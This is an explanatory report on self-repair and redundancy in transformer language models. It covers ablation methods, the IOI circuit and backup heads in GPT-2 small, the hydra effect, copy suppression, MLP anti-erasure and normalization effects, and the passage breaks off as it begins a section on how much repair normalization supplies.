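# Redundancy and self-repair around stable circuits in larger language models

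## What are circuits, ablation and self-repair?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives every possible next word a score. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain those scores from the model's internal parts. Its most common experiment resembles a lesion study in neuroscience. Researchers switch off one part, run the model again and see what gets worse. Performance often drops less than the part's own contribution would suggest, because other parts make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It makes it hard to tell what a part does by removing it, and it raises the question of whether models keep the same core parts for a task as they grow and add more and more backups around them.

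### How a transformer arrives at a score

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons that works on one position at a time.

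Each of these components reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in without overwriting what was there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and stress that it does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Whatever a component reads therefore splits exactly into contributions from identifiable earlier components. Wang (2026) uses this property in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* to chart every possible connection in a model.

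After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one raw score per token, the logit. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too, apart from a constant:

logit of token t = w·c₀ + w·c₁ + … + w·cₙ

Here w is the unembedding row for token t, c₀ is the starting vector, and c₁ to cₙ are the outputs of the components. The model rescales the final vector before this step, but researchers usually hold the scale fixed so that the score remains a plain sum. They can then use the formula to calculate how much each head added to a token's score, in logits.

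The standard test case is the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary" and the obvious wrong one is "John". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so anything that raises both equally cancels out. Across 100,000 such prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

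### Circuits

A model can be viewed as a network of components joined by the residual stream, and a circuit is the small part of that network responsible for a given behavior. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for the IOI task that works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, raising its score. GPT-2 small has three name-mover heads: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

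The full circuit has 26 heads. The model kept 87% of its logit difference when everything outside the circuit was knocked out, which is what researchers mean by calling a circuit faithful. Eight of the 26 heads contribute little to the answer until the name-mover heads are removed. The primary circuit excludes these eight because it contains only the components that carry out the task in the undamaged model.

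Later studies mostly find circuits by automated search and choose their own thresholds for faithfulness. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, look for the smallest circuit that retains at least 80% of the model's performance. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two search methods on the same tasks and models, and the two circuits for a task shared only 23% of their combined components. Circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks shared 56%. The circuit found for a task therefore depends partly on the search method, so anyone comparing circuits across model sizes has to use the same method throughout.

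### Ablation

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something else and letting the rest of the model run. Three kinds of replacement are common.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. They also found the results noisy in practice.

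Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts, which keeps what is constant across the set and removes what varies. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, "Interpretability in the Wild" averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, so that a head's output kept information about the sentence's grammar but not about which name appeared twice.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output that the same component produced on a different input. The effect varies a good deal from one replacement to another, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts in *The Hydra Effect*.

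Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend taking the replacement from a second, carefully chosen prompt. The two prompts can differ in a single respect, which makes the experiment precise, and the model stays closer to states that it reaches in normal use. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, but the methods are not interchangeable. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat them as unequal doses of one disturbance. Each method removes some of the signal that separates the right answer from the wrong one, and how much it removes depends on the data. If one experiment zeroes a head and another resamples it, a difference between their results may come from the dose rather than the head.

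### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A head can matter in two ways. It can push the answer's score up itself, or it can supply something that later components need.

A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's score without passing through any later component, which is its term in the sum above. To measure how an ablation changes the direct effect, researchers replace the component's output and hold every other component's output at its value from the undamaged run. The total effect is the change in the model's output when they ablate the component and let all later components respond.

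The direct and total effects can differ widely. The heads that steer attention away from "John" write very little in the direction of either name, so their direct effect is small. But the name-mover heads depend on them, and disrupting that link greatly lowers the logit difference. Given cases like this, we would expect the total effect of removing a helpful component to be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later components that rely on it. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was instead smaller for most prompts and most layers of a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They traced the gap to later layers that changed their output after the ablation, a pattern they named the hydra effect.

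Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap into a measurement:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after ablating a head and letting the rest of the model recompute. ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Resample ablation replaces its output with one from unrelated text, which shouldn't favor the correct token, so the direct effect drops to roughly zero and ΔDE is about −0.5. If nothing else in the model responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has restored three fifths of the head's contribution.

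The formula can also give a negative number. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, the result would be −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, not repair, because later components did worse without something they depended on. If the logit does not fall at all, self-repair equals or exceeds the original direct effect. Both outcomes occur in real models.

Self-repair is hard to express as a percentage when a head's direct effect is small. If a head's direct effect on a token is 0.01 and the logit happens to rise by 0.05 after ablation, the head counts as 600% repaired, which is meaningless. Rushing and Nanda therefore do much of their analysis on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect is largest, and even there they treat the percentages as rough guides.

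The same calculation works for a set of heads. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) call the direct effect lost from the damaged components the deficit, and the drop that remains at the output the output harm. Repair is the deficit minus the output harm. In the example above, the deficit would be 0.5, the output harm 0.2 and the repair 0.3. Gupta and colleagues measure everything in the logit difference between two names, while Rushing and Nanda use the logit of the correct token alone, which matters when comparing numbers between the two papers.

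A positive figure means that other parts of the model offset some of the loss, but it doesn't show whether they did so in response to the damage or for some other reason.

### Redundancy and backup

A model can still perform a task after losing a head, even without self-repair. For example, if two heads each add 1.0 to the logit difference and nothing else contributes, ablating one without changing the other's output lowers the difference from 2.0 to 1.0. The deficit and the output harm are both 1.0, so self-repair is zero, but the model still ranks "Mary" above "John". This is parallel redundancy, in which several components do the same work at the same time. The three name-mover heads of GPT-2 small are a real case, since all three copy the correct name in the undamaged model.

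Now suppose one head adds 1.0 and another only 0.1, and the weaker head rises to 0.7 once the stronger one is ablated. The logit difference falls from 1.1 to 0.7. The deficit is again 1.0, but the output harm is only 0.4, so self-repair is 0.6. The weaker head is a backup head, which contributes little until the primary heads are ablated and then contributes more. Counting right answers would give the same result in both examples. Telling them apart requires measuring what each surviving head contributes before and after the ablation.

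Heimersheim and Nanda compare redundant components to an OR gate, which turns on if either of its inputs is on. Breaking one input has no effect while the other is on, so an experimenter who removes components one at a time can conclude that neither matters. Starting with both broken and repairing one at a time reveals both components, because either repair restores the behavior. Wang and colleagues similarly imagine a model with two identical circuits side by side. A search could find one circuit, which is perfectly faithful, and stop without finding the other.

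Backup heads are even harder to spot. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical when components are tested one at a time in the undamaged model. The paper therefore defines a backup by comparing the effect of ablating a head when the primary heads are in place with the effect when they are removed. If the effect is larger with the primary heads removed, the head is a backup for them.

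"Backup" in this sense describes a head's role in one task, and the head may not act as a backup elsewhere. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads of the IOI task sometimes move names on more general text even without ablation.

### Three claims about model size

The idea that larger models surround a stable circuit with more redundancy combines three claims:

1. The primary circuit for a task persists as models get larger.
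2. Larger models have more spare components for it.
3. In larger models, the rest of the network repairs a larger share of the damage to that circuit.

They fit together, and if all three held, ablation would be most misleading in the largest models. An experimenter could remove the same circuit from a small and a large model, see less harm in the large one, and wrongly infer that the large model doesn't rely on it.

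But any of the three can be true while the others are false. Persistence describes the undamaged model, and a circuit could appear in every model from the smallest to the largest without having any backup components. "The same circuit" here has to mean the same kinds of heads doing the same jobs in the same order, because models of different sizes have different numbers of layers and heads, so head 9.6 in one has no counterpart in another.

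Having more spares does not guarantee more repair. If forty heads each raise their contribution to the answer's logit by 0.01, they restore 0.4 logits in total, while two heads that each raise theirs by 0.3 restore 0.6. Some repair comes instead from heads that normally lower the answer's score and lower it less after damage. Gupta and colleagues found that, when they compared models at equal deficits, larger models repaired a smaller share of the deficit. Finding more spares in large models therefore does not show that they withstand damage better.

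Much of the work on model size uses Pythia, a suite of models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). All of them were trained on the same data in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens, so differences between them cannot come from differences in training data.

In the Pythia suite, the number of attention heads does not always rise with the number of parameters. Pythia-410M has 384 heads (24 layers of 16), Pythia-1B has only 128 despite having more than twice as many parameters, and Pythia-12B has 1,440. The number of backup heads could triple or shrink between two of these models simply because the total number of heads did, so the share of a model's heads that act as backups is more informative than their number.

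## How did researchers find that language models compensate for removed parts?

Researchers found self-repair by accident, while removing attention heads for other reasons. The earliest of these experiments asked how many heads a transformer needs.

### The pruning studies of 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the outputs of attention heads to zero in two trained models without retraining them. One model translated English into French, and the other was BERT, a Google language model, tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the translation model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, only 8 of the 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and in four of those cases the translations improved. Most layers worked about as well with one head as with all 12 or 16. When the researchers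 removed heads from across the whole model, scores held until about 20% of the translation model's heads or 40% of BERT's were gone, then fell sharply.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned an English-to-Russian translation model by giving each encoder head a gate that could close and continuing training with a penalty for open gates. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of translation quality. As the number of heads shrank, the remaining heads took over some of the removed heads' functions. For example, heads that had attended to neighboring words also began to track grammatical relations.

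The surviving heads took on new functions here because training changed their weights. Self-repair, by contrast, happens within a single run of a model whose weights stay fixed. Michel and colleagues kept the weights fixed but recorded only the model's overall score, so they could not tell whether the other heads responded. The 2019 studies therefore showed redundancy but not self-repair.

### Tracing the IOI circuit

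Wang and colleagues measured individual heads before and after an ablation while studying how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" over "John" in the IOI task. They started at the output and worked backwards with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on an IOI prompt and on a matching prompt with three unrelated names. Then they replaced one head's output on the first prompt with its output on the second, but only along the routes from that head to a chosen destination, and held all the other heads in between at their original values. When the destination is the logits, the change in the logit difference is close to the head's direct effect, although it also includes whatever later MLP layers do with the head's output.

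Only a few of the 144 heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference considerably, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three are the name-mover heads, which gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. The more they attended to a name, the more they raised its score. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names in the same way but lower the names' scores. Wang and colleagues call them negative name-mover heads and speculate that they hedge against confident mistakes.

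Wang and colleagues then used path patching to find what directs the name-mover heads to "Mary". They found four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). These heads attend to the second "John" and pass on which name occurs twice and where it first occurred, which makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". When the researchers reversed both pieces of information, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary". Patching one step further back, they found the heads that detect the repetition.

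| Group | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each position which token came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name-mover heads away from "John" |
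| Name-mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Supply the answer when the name-mover heads are gone |

### The backup heads

Since every function in the circuit seemed to have several heads, Wang and colleagues suspected they had missed some name-mover heads. To check, they ablated all three known name-mover heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had appeared to be the main source of the answer.

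They then repeated the path patching in the damaged model to see where the answer was coming from. Heads that had helped slightly before were now the main contributors. The negative heads pushed against "Mary" less than before, and head 10.7 now pushed in its favor. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later linked this to a change in attention, reporting that without the right input from the name-mover heads, the negative heads no longer attend more to "Mary" than to "John".

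Wang and colleagues identified eight backup heads by taking every head that belonged to no other group and changed the logit difference by more than 2% after the ablation. They describe the choice as arbitrary and add that a different selection would not change the circuit's behavior much. In the undamaged model, four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble name-mover heads. Two (10.2 and 11.9) attend to both names equally and copy both, 11.2 favors "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John".

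At least two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot be responding to the ablation of 9.6 and 9.9, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot change each other's output. Ahmad and colleagues left 9.0 and 9.7 out of a retest for this reason. If the measured effect of these two heads grew after the ablation, it was because later MLP layers or the final rescaling processed the same output differently.

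The main result held up when Gong and colleagues repeated the ablation in 2026. The logit difference fell 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network at each training step and so trains it to work with parts missing.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

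Researchers also found a weakness in how they judged circuits because of the backup heads. Faithfulness depends on the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model and F(C) is the average when all heads outside circuit C are mean-ablated. This gap is 0.46 for the 26-head circuit.

But a circuit can be faithful without containing any backup heads. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so judged by faithfulness alone, it looks better than the circuit that includes the backup heads.

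They therefore added a second criterion, completeness. A circuit is complete if it continues to match the model when both suffer the same damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this quantity should be small:

incompleteness = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

Here C∖K is the circuit without the heads in K, and M∖K is the whole model without them. If K is the three name-mover heads, the 13-head circuit has no heads left to copy "Mary", but the whole model performs almost as well as before. This large gap in performance shows that the circuit is incomplete.

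A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They drew sets at random, removed whole groups such as all the S-inhibition heads, and ran a greedy search that repeatedly drew a few heads at random and added to K the one that widened the gap most. The 26-head circuit did well on random sets and whole groups, where the 13-head circuit clearly failed. However, the greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's full logit difference. One of the sets it found combined two name-mover heads, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and Wang and colleagues could not explain what such mixtures had in common. The search found gaps about as large in the 13-head circuit. Adding the eight backup heads had fixed the problem they knew about, but the circuit still failed under the greedy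 search, the hardest of the three tests.

The third criterion, minimality, guards against the opposite error of including heads that do nothing. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which this quantity is large:

minimality score = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

Once the heads in K are gone, removing v as well should make a clear difference. The choice of K is crucial for a backup head, because its contribution may show only when the name-mover heads are already missing. All 26 heads passed, but passing required an effect of only 1% of the original logit difference. Removing S-inhibition head 8.10 after the other three S-inhibition heads cut the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, while removing backup head 9.0 after the name-mover and negative heads cut it only from 0.45 to 0.41.

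All these tests left the MLP layers running. Ablating any one of them did little harm, except for the first. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all the layers after the first together, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The MLP layers therefore matter for the task, but the researchers could not tell how much of the recovery came from them.

### The hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to automate the search for circuits by ablating one component after another. They noticed that each ablation changed how the rest of the network behaved, and made that the subject of their study. They tested factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts from a dataset called Counterfact. For example, the model should complete "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" with "baseball".

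The researchers ablated whole layers rather than selected heads, replacing the output of either all the attention heads in a layer or its MLP. They did this at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. They measured the logit of the model's top-ranked token relative to the average logit of the whole vocabulary, so they didn't need a wrong answer for comparison.

This gave them a direct effect and a total effect for every layer on every prompt. Across most of the network, the two were only weakly correlated. Removing a layer that added a lot to the answer's score could do almost no harm. The two measures agreed well only in the late layers, where few later components remain to respond to a removal.

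To find out which layers compensated, McGrath and colleagues recorded the direct effect of every layer in a normal run, then ablated one layer and recorded the effects again. Information flows only forwards, so only the ablated layer and those after it could change. In the examples they show, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer and the other attention layers hardly changed.

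Late MLP layers also helped the model recover, alongside the later attention layer that added more to the leading token's score. In the undamaged model, many of these MLP layers lower that score, and they lower it more when the attention layers have raised it more. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure. When an attention layer was removed, the MLP layers subtracted less, which restored some of the lost score.

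The next step was to measure this over all prompts and layers. For each ablation, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later components:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

They then fitted a straight line relating compensation to the ablated layer's original direct effect. A slope of 1 would mean that the network makes up for the whole loss on average, and a slope of 0 that it makes up for none. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the network restored about 70% of the loss. If an attention layer there had added 2.0 to the answer's logit, removing it would typically lower the logit by only about 0.6. The slope stayed below 1 for every attention layer after the thirteenth, so on average the repair was incomplete.

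The line fit best for attention layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The size of the loss therefore predicted compensation closely, but this does not mean that the network restored 92% of the loss. When that layer was ablated, nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less. Little came from another attention layer taking over, which is the behavior that gave the hydra effect its name. Later attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was further from the output.

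The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for self-repair. Because the experiment removed whole layers, it could not identify which heads in layer 20 responded, or whether the same heads respond on other prompts. It also did not show whether layer 20 restored only the answer's score or also replaced information that later layers would have used.

### Why neither study bears on model size

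GPT-2 small lost only 5% of its whole logit difference, while the much larger Chinchilla model failed to restore about 30% of the direct effect that was removed. These percentages are shares of different quantities, so they don't show that the larger model repairs itself less well. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4.0, loses heads that supplied 1.0 of it, and has other components that restore 0.8. Its logit difference has dropped by 5%, but 20% of the removed contribution is still missing. The studies also removed different parts, three selected heads in GPT-2 small and an entire layer in Chinchilla, and replaced them in different ways.

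Even with matching measurements, the comparison would cover only one model and one kind of task on each side. The two models differ in training data and use of dropout as well as size, and one task is to complete a sentence with one of two names, while the other is to recall a fact. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. There too, only a few heads directly influenced the answer, but some of them did not attend to the two names. The analysis did not cover backup heads.

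Rushing and Nanda considered both settings too narrow to show how common self-repair is. They ablated individual heads in models of several families and sizes on ordinary text, and found self-repair there too. It was usually partial, and for the same head it varied widely from one token to the next.

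## Which parts of the model do the compensating?

After an ablation, an answer can regain some of its score in four ways. Backup heads attend more to the answer, copy-suppression heads subtract less from it, neurons in the MLP layers stop erasing it, and the final normalization enlarges whatever is left. Much of the evidence on how these effects combine comes from Rushing and Nanda's experiments on ordinary text.

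### Removing one head at a time

Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the Pile, the text collection used to train it. For every token, they recorded each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They then resample-ablated one head at a time and recorded how far that logit fell. For many heads, the average fall was smaller than the average direct effect.

They repeated the experiment on other Pythia models, GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Meta's Llama-7B. For Llama-7B, they used fewer than a million tokens. On the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, though usually not enough to cancel the loss of that effect.

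Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M to show how much the amount of repair varied. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's score. For head 20.14, a large direct effect did not predict how far removing the head would lower the logit. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same weak relationship when they removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had suspected this was because removing a layer was too drastic, but the relationship was still weak when they removed single heads.

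These models range from GPT-2 small to one with 7 billion parameters, so self-repair occurs in both small and large models. The comparison does not show whether self-repair grows with size, because the researchers did not match the damage across models, and a model whose heads contribute more has more to restore. The model families also differ in training data and architecture.

To see where the repair came from, Rushing and Nanda split it into three terms:

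self-repair = Σ ΔDE of later heads + Σ ΔDE of later MLP layers + normalization

ΔDE is again the change in a component's direct effect. The researchers measured the first two terms and took normalization to be whatever remained.

### Backup heads that attend more

An attention head computes where to attend by comparing a query, computed from the vector at the current position, with a key from each position available to it. In the IOI task, the name-mover heads write "Mary" into the residual stream vector at the last position. Later heads compute their queries from that vector, so the name-mover heads can influence where the later heads attend.

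In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues estimated this influence from the weights of GPT-2 small, without running any prompts. For each of 141 names, they worked out what a name-mover head writes when it copies that name, then calculated how strongly that output would draw a later head's attention to each of the 141 names. For backup heads, the copied name tended to rank low. A name-mover head that copies "Mary" therefore steers the backup heads' attention away from "Mary". When the name-mover head is removed, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more, and because they copy what they attend to, the score for "Mary" rises.

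To test whether backup heads detect the part of the name-mover output that raises the logit of "Mary", McDougall and colleagues removed that part from what the backup heads received in their queries. Most backup heads contributed about as much as before, so something else in the output must control them. The researchers could not identify it.

Two experiments by Rushing and Nanda support the idea that some heads contribute less when their work has already been done. In GPT-2 medium, they tripled the output of head 21.1 and added it to the vector that the same head reads, and the head's direct effect shrank. In the IOI task, they gave the backup heads the vector that the name-mover heads normally read, from before any name had been copied, and the backup heads began to copy names. But they also report, without a systematic test, that previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to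 be repaired.

The direct link from name-mover heads to backup heads may not be the main one in other models. Gupta and colleagues tested it in Pythia with what they call retrieval heads, a wider group that includes heads like the name-movers. They removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected backup heads. If the backup heads were responding directly to that output, they should have contributed more. Their contributions barely changed or fell slightly, although the same heads contributed more when the retrieval heads were ablated outright. The backup heads seem to respond to wider changes in the computation, perhaps passed on by other components. The weights of GPT-2 small show that it has a direct link, but we can't tell from them how much of the repair depends on it.

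A similar shift can happen inside a single head. Attention weights must add up to one, so lowering the weight on one position raises it elsewhere. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that divides its attention equally between two positions holding the same information. Blocking either position sends all the attention to the other, so the head's output changes only when both are blocked. This matters when researchers intervene on where a head attends, but not when they replace the head's whole output, because that also removes the effect of any shift in attention.

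### Copy-suppression heads that subtract less

Language models are prone to repeating words. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" again. Head 10.7, one of the negative name-mover heads from the IOI circuit, counteracts this in three steps:

1. Earlier components write a prediction of "love" into the residual stream.
2. Head 10.7 computes its query from that vector and attends to the earlier "love" in the text.
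3. The head then lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues checked the last two steps in the weights. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, a vector that predicts a given token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. For 84.7%, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. When they removed everything the head does except these two steps, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained on ordinary web text.

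This explains why the suppression weakens after damage. Without the name-mover heads, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend less to that name and reduce its score by less. Both heads follow the same rule as before, and neither takes over copying "Mary".

To measure how much this matters, the researchers ablated the name-mover heads and compared each later head's contribution before and after. A head's share of the repair is

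share = (y − x) / Σ(y − x)

where x is its contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, y is its contribution afterwards, and the sum runs over everything downstream of the name-mover heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%. The backup heads supplied another part by the different mechanism described above. The figure comes from one task in one small model, so it is not an estimate of how much self-repair copy suppression explains in general.

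Gupta and colleagues made a similar calculation for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. When they set the ten leading retrieval heads to zero, the model restored 0.97 logits. Suppression release supplied 0.32 logits, all other heads and MLP layers together supplied 0.51, and most of the remainder came from normalization. Release can add at most 0.41 logits, because that is all the copy-suppression heads subtract in the undamaged model. When they removed twenty or more heads, the other components restored at least twice as much as release did.

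Copy suppression can also hide the loss of a head that lowers scores. If an experimenter ablates head 10.7, the prediction it would have reduced stays strong, so head 11.10 suppresses it more. The experimenter would then underestimate how much head 10.7 normally subtracts. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker examples in Pythia, but they did not work out the mechanism in those models. Gupta and colleagues found less suppression available for release in the larger Pythia models.

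### MLP neurons that stop erasing

MLP layers can restore a score in much the same way. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. When the head is ablated, the neuron stops subtracting. The logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0, so self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It requires the neuron to respond to the head itself. If both were responding to something earlier in the model, the neuron would keep subtracting after the head was ablated.

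McGrath and colleagues had seen whole MLP layers erase less after damage. Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible, starting in Pythia-160M with head 10.11, which comes just before the final MLP layer. They ablated the head and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer restored the most. For each token, they found the neuron that restored the most. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's score, and it lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised the score even before the ablation, so measuring only the whole layer would not have revealed the erasure inside it.

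They next ablated one late head with a large direct effect in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Llama-7B. A few neurons often made up for a considerable share of the loss. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

A layer's repair is the net effect of changes in many neurons, some helpful and some harmful. Rushing and Nanda ranked neurons from most helpful to most harmful, so the top neurons can add up to more than 100% of the repair because harmful changes elsewhere offset part of their effect. They estimate that about 60% of the neurons hardly changed, while the other 40% changed by small amounts that largely canceled out. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked repairing neuron was an eraser, meaning that it lowered the correct token's score on average before the ablation.

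The neurons involved also depend on the text. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda suggest these may be suppression neurons, which lower the probabilities of particular groups of related tokens. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that suppression neurons are most concentrated in the last few layers of every model it examines. Neurons there can respond to nearly every head in the model, because nearly every head comes before them.

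Some cancellation between layers is normal even in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighboring layers write into the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbors was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Changing the strength of one layer's output changed the next layer's correction to match. Ablating the first layer would therefore shrink the correction, which could produce self-repair. However, the pattern cannot be necessary for self-repair, because GPT-2 repairs itself and was one of the two families without the pattern.

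### The final normalization

The rescaling step just before the logits divides the final vector by a factor proportional to the vector's length. GPT-2 and Pythia do this with LayerNorm, and Llama uses a close variant. Calculations of direct effects hold the factor fixed, but a real ablation changes it. If the ablation shortens the vector, the model divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the vector has a larger effect on the logits.

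The size of this effect is easiest to derive for a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. Pythia runs the attention heads and the MLP of each layer in parallel, so no later component can respond to the ablation. Let r be the final vector, w the unembedding row for the correct token and S the scaling factor. Leaving aside constants, the original logit is

logit = w·r / S

The ablation changes the vector by Δh and the scaling factor to S′, which gives

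new logit = w·(r + Δh) / S′

The change in the head's direct effect, measured at the original scale, is ΔDE = w·Δh / S. Substituting this in gives

new logit = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

and subtracting the original logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term is the boost to the existing score. The second is the loss of the head's contribution, which is also slightly enlarged.

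Take an invented case in which S/S′ is 1.02, the correct token's logit is 15 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. Then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

Self-repair is −0.21 − (−0.5) = 0.29. A 2% change in scale restores more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component changes its output. The effect is this large because the 2% applies to the whole logit of 15, while the head supplied only 0.5 of it.

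The vector tends to get shorter because heads often write in a direction that the rest of the vector already points in. Removing such a head takes away some of the length, and replacing its output with one from unrelated text is unlikely to restore it. Rushing and Nanda checked this for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The scaling factor fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping. Only normalization could have caused this, since nothing else comes after that layer. The methods don't always differ this much. For one head in GPT-2 small, all three changed the scale by similar amounts.

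Normalization restores much less of the model's preference between two answers, because it enlarges the wrong answer's logit too. Suppose the wrong answer in the invented case has a logit of 12 and receives nothing from the ablated head. The original logit difference is 3, and without rescaling, ablation would reduce it to 2.5. With rescaling, the two logits become 14.79 and 12.24, a difference of 2.55. Self-repair is therefore 0.29 when measured on the correct token's logit, but only 0.05 when measured on the logit difference.

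### How much of the repair comes from normalization?

Published estimates of normalization's share range from possibly 30% down to at most 4.5%, but they are shares of different things.

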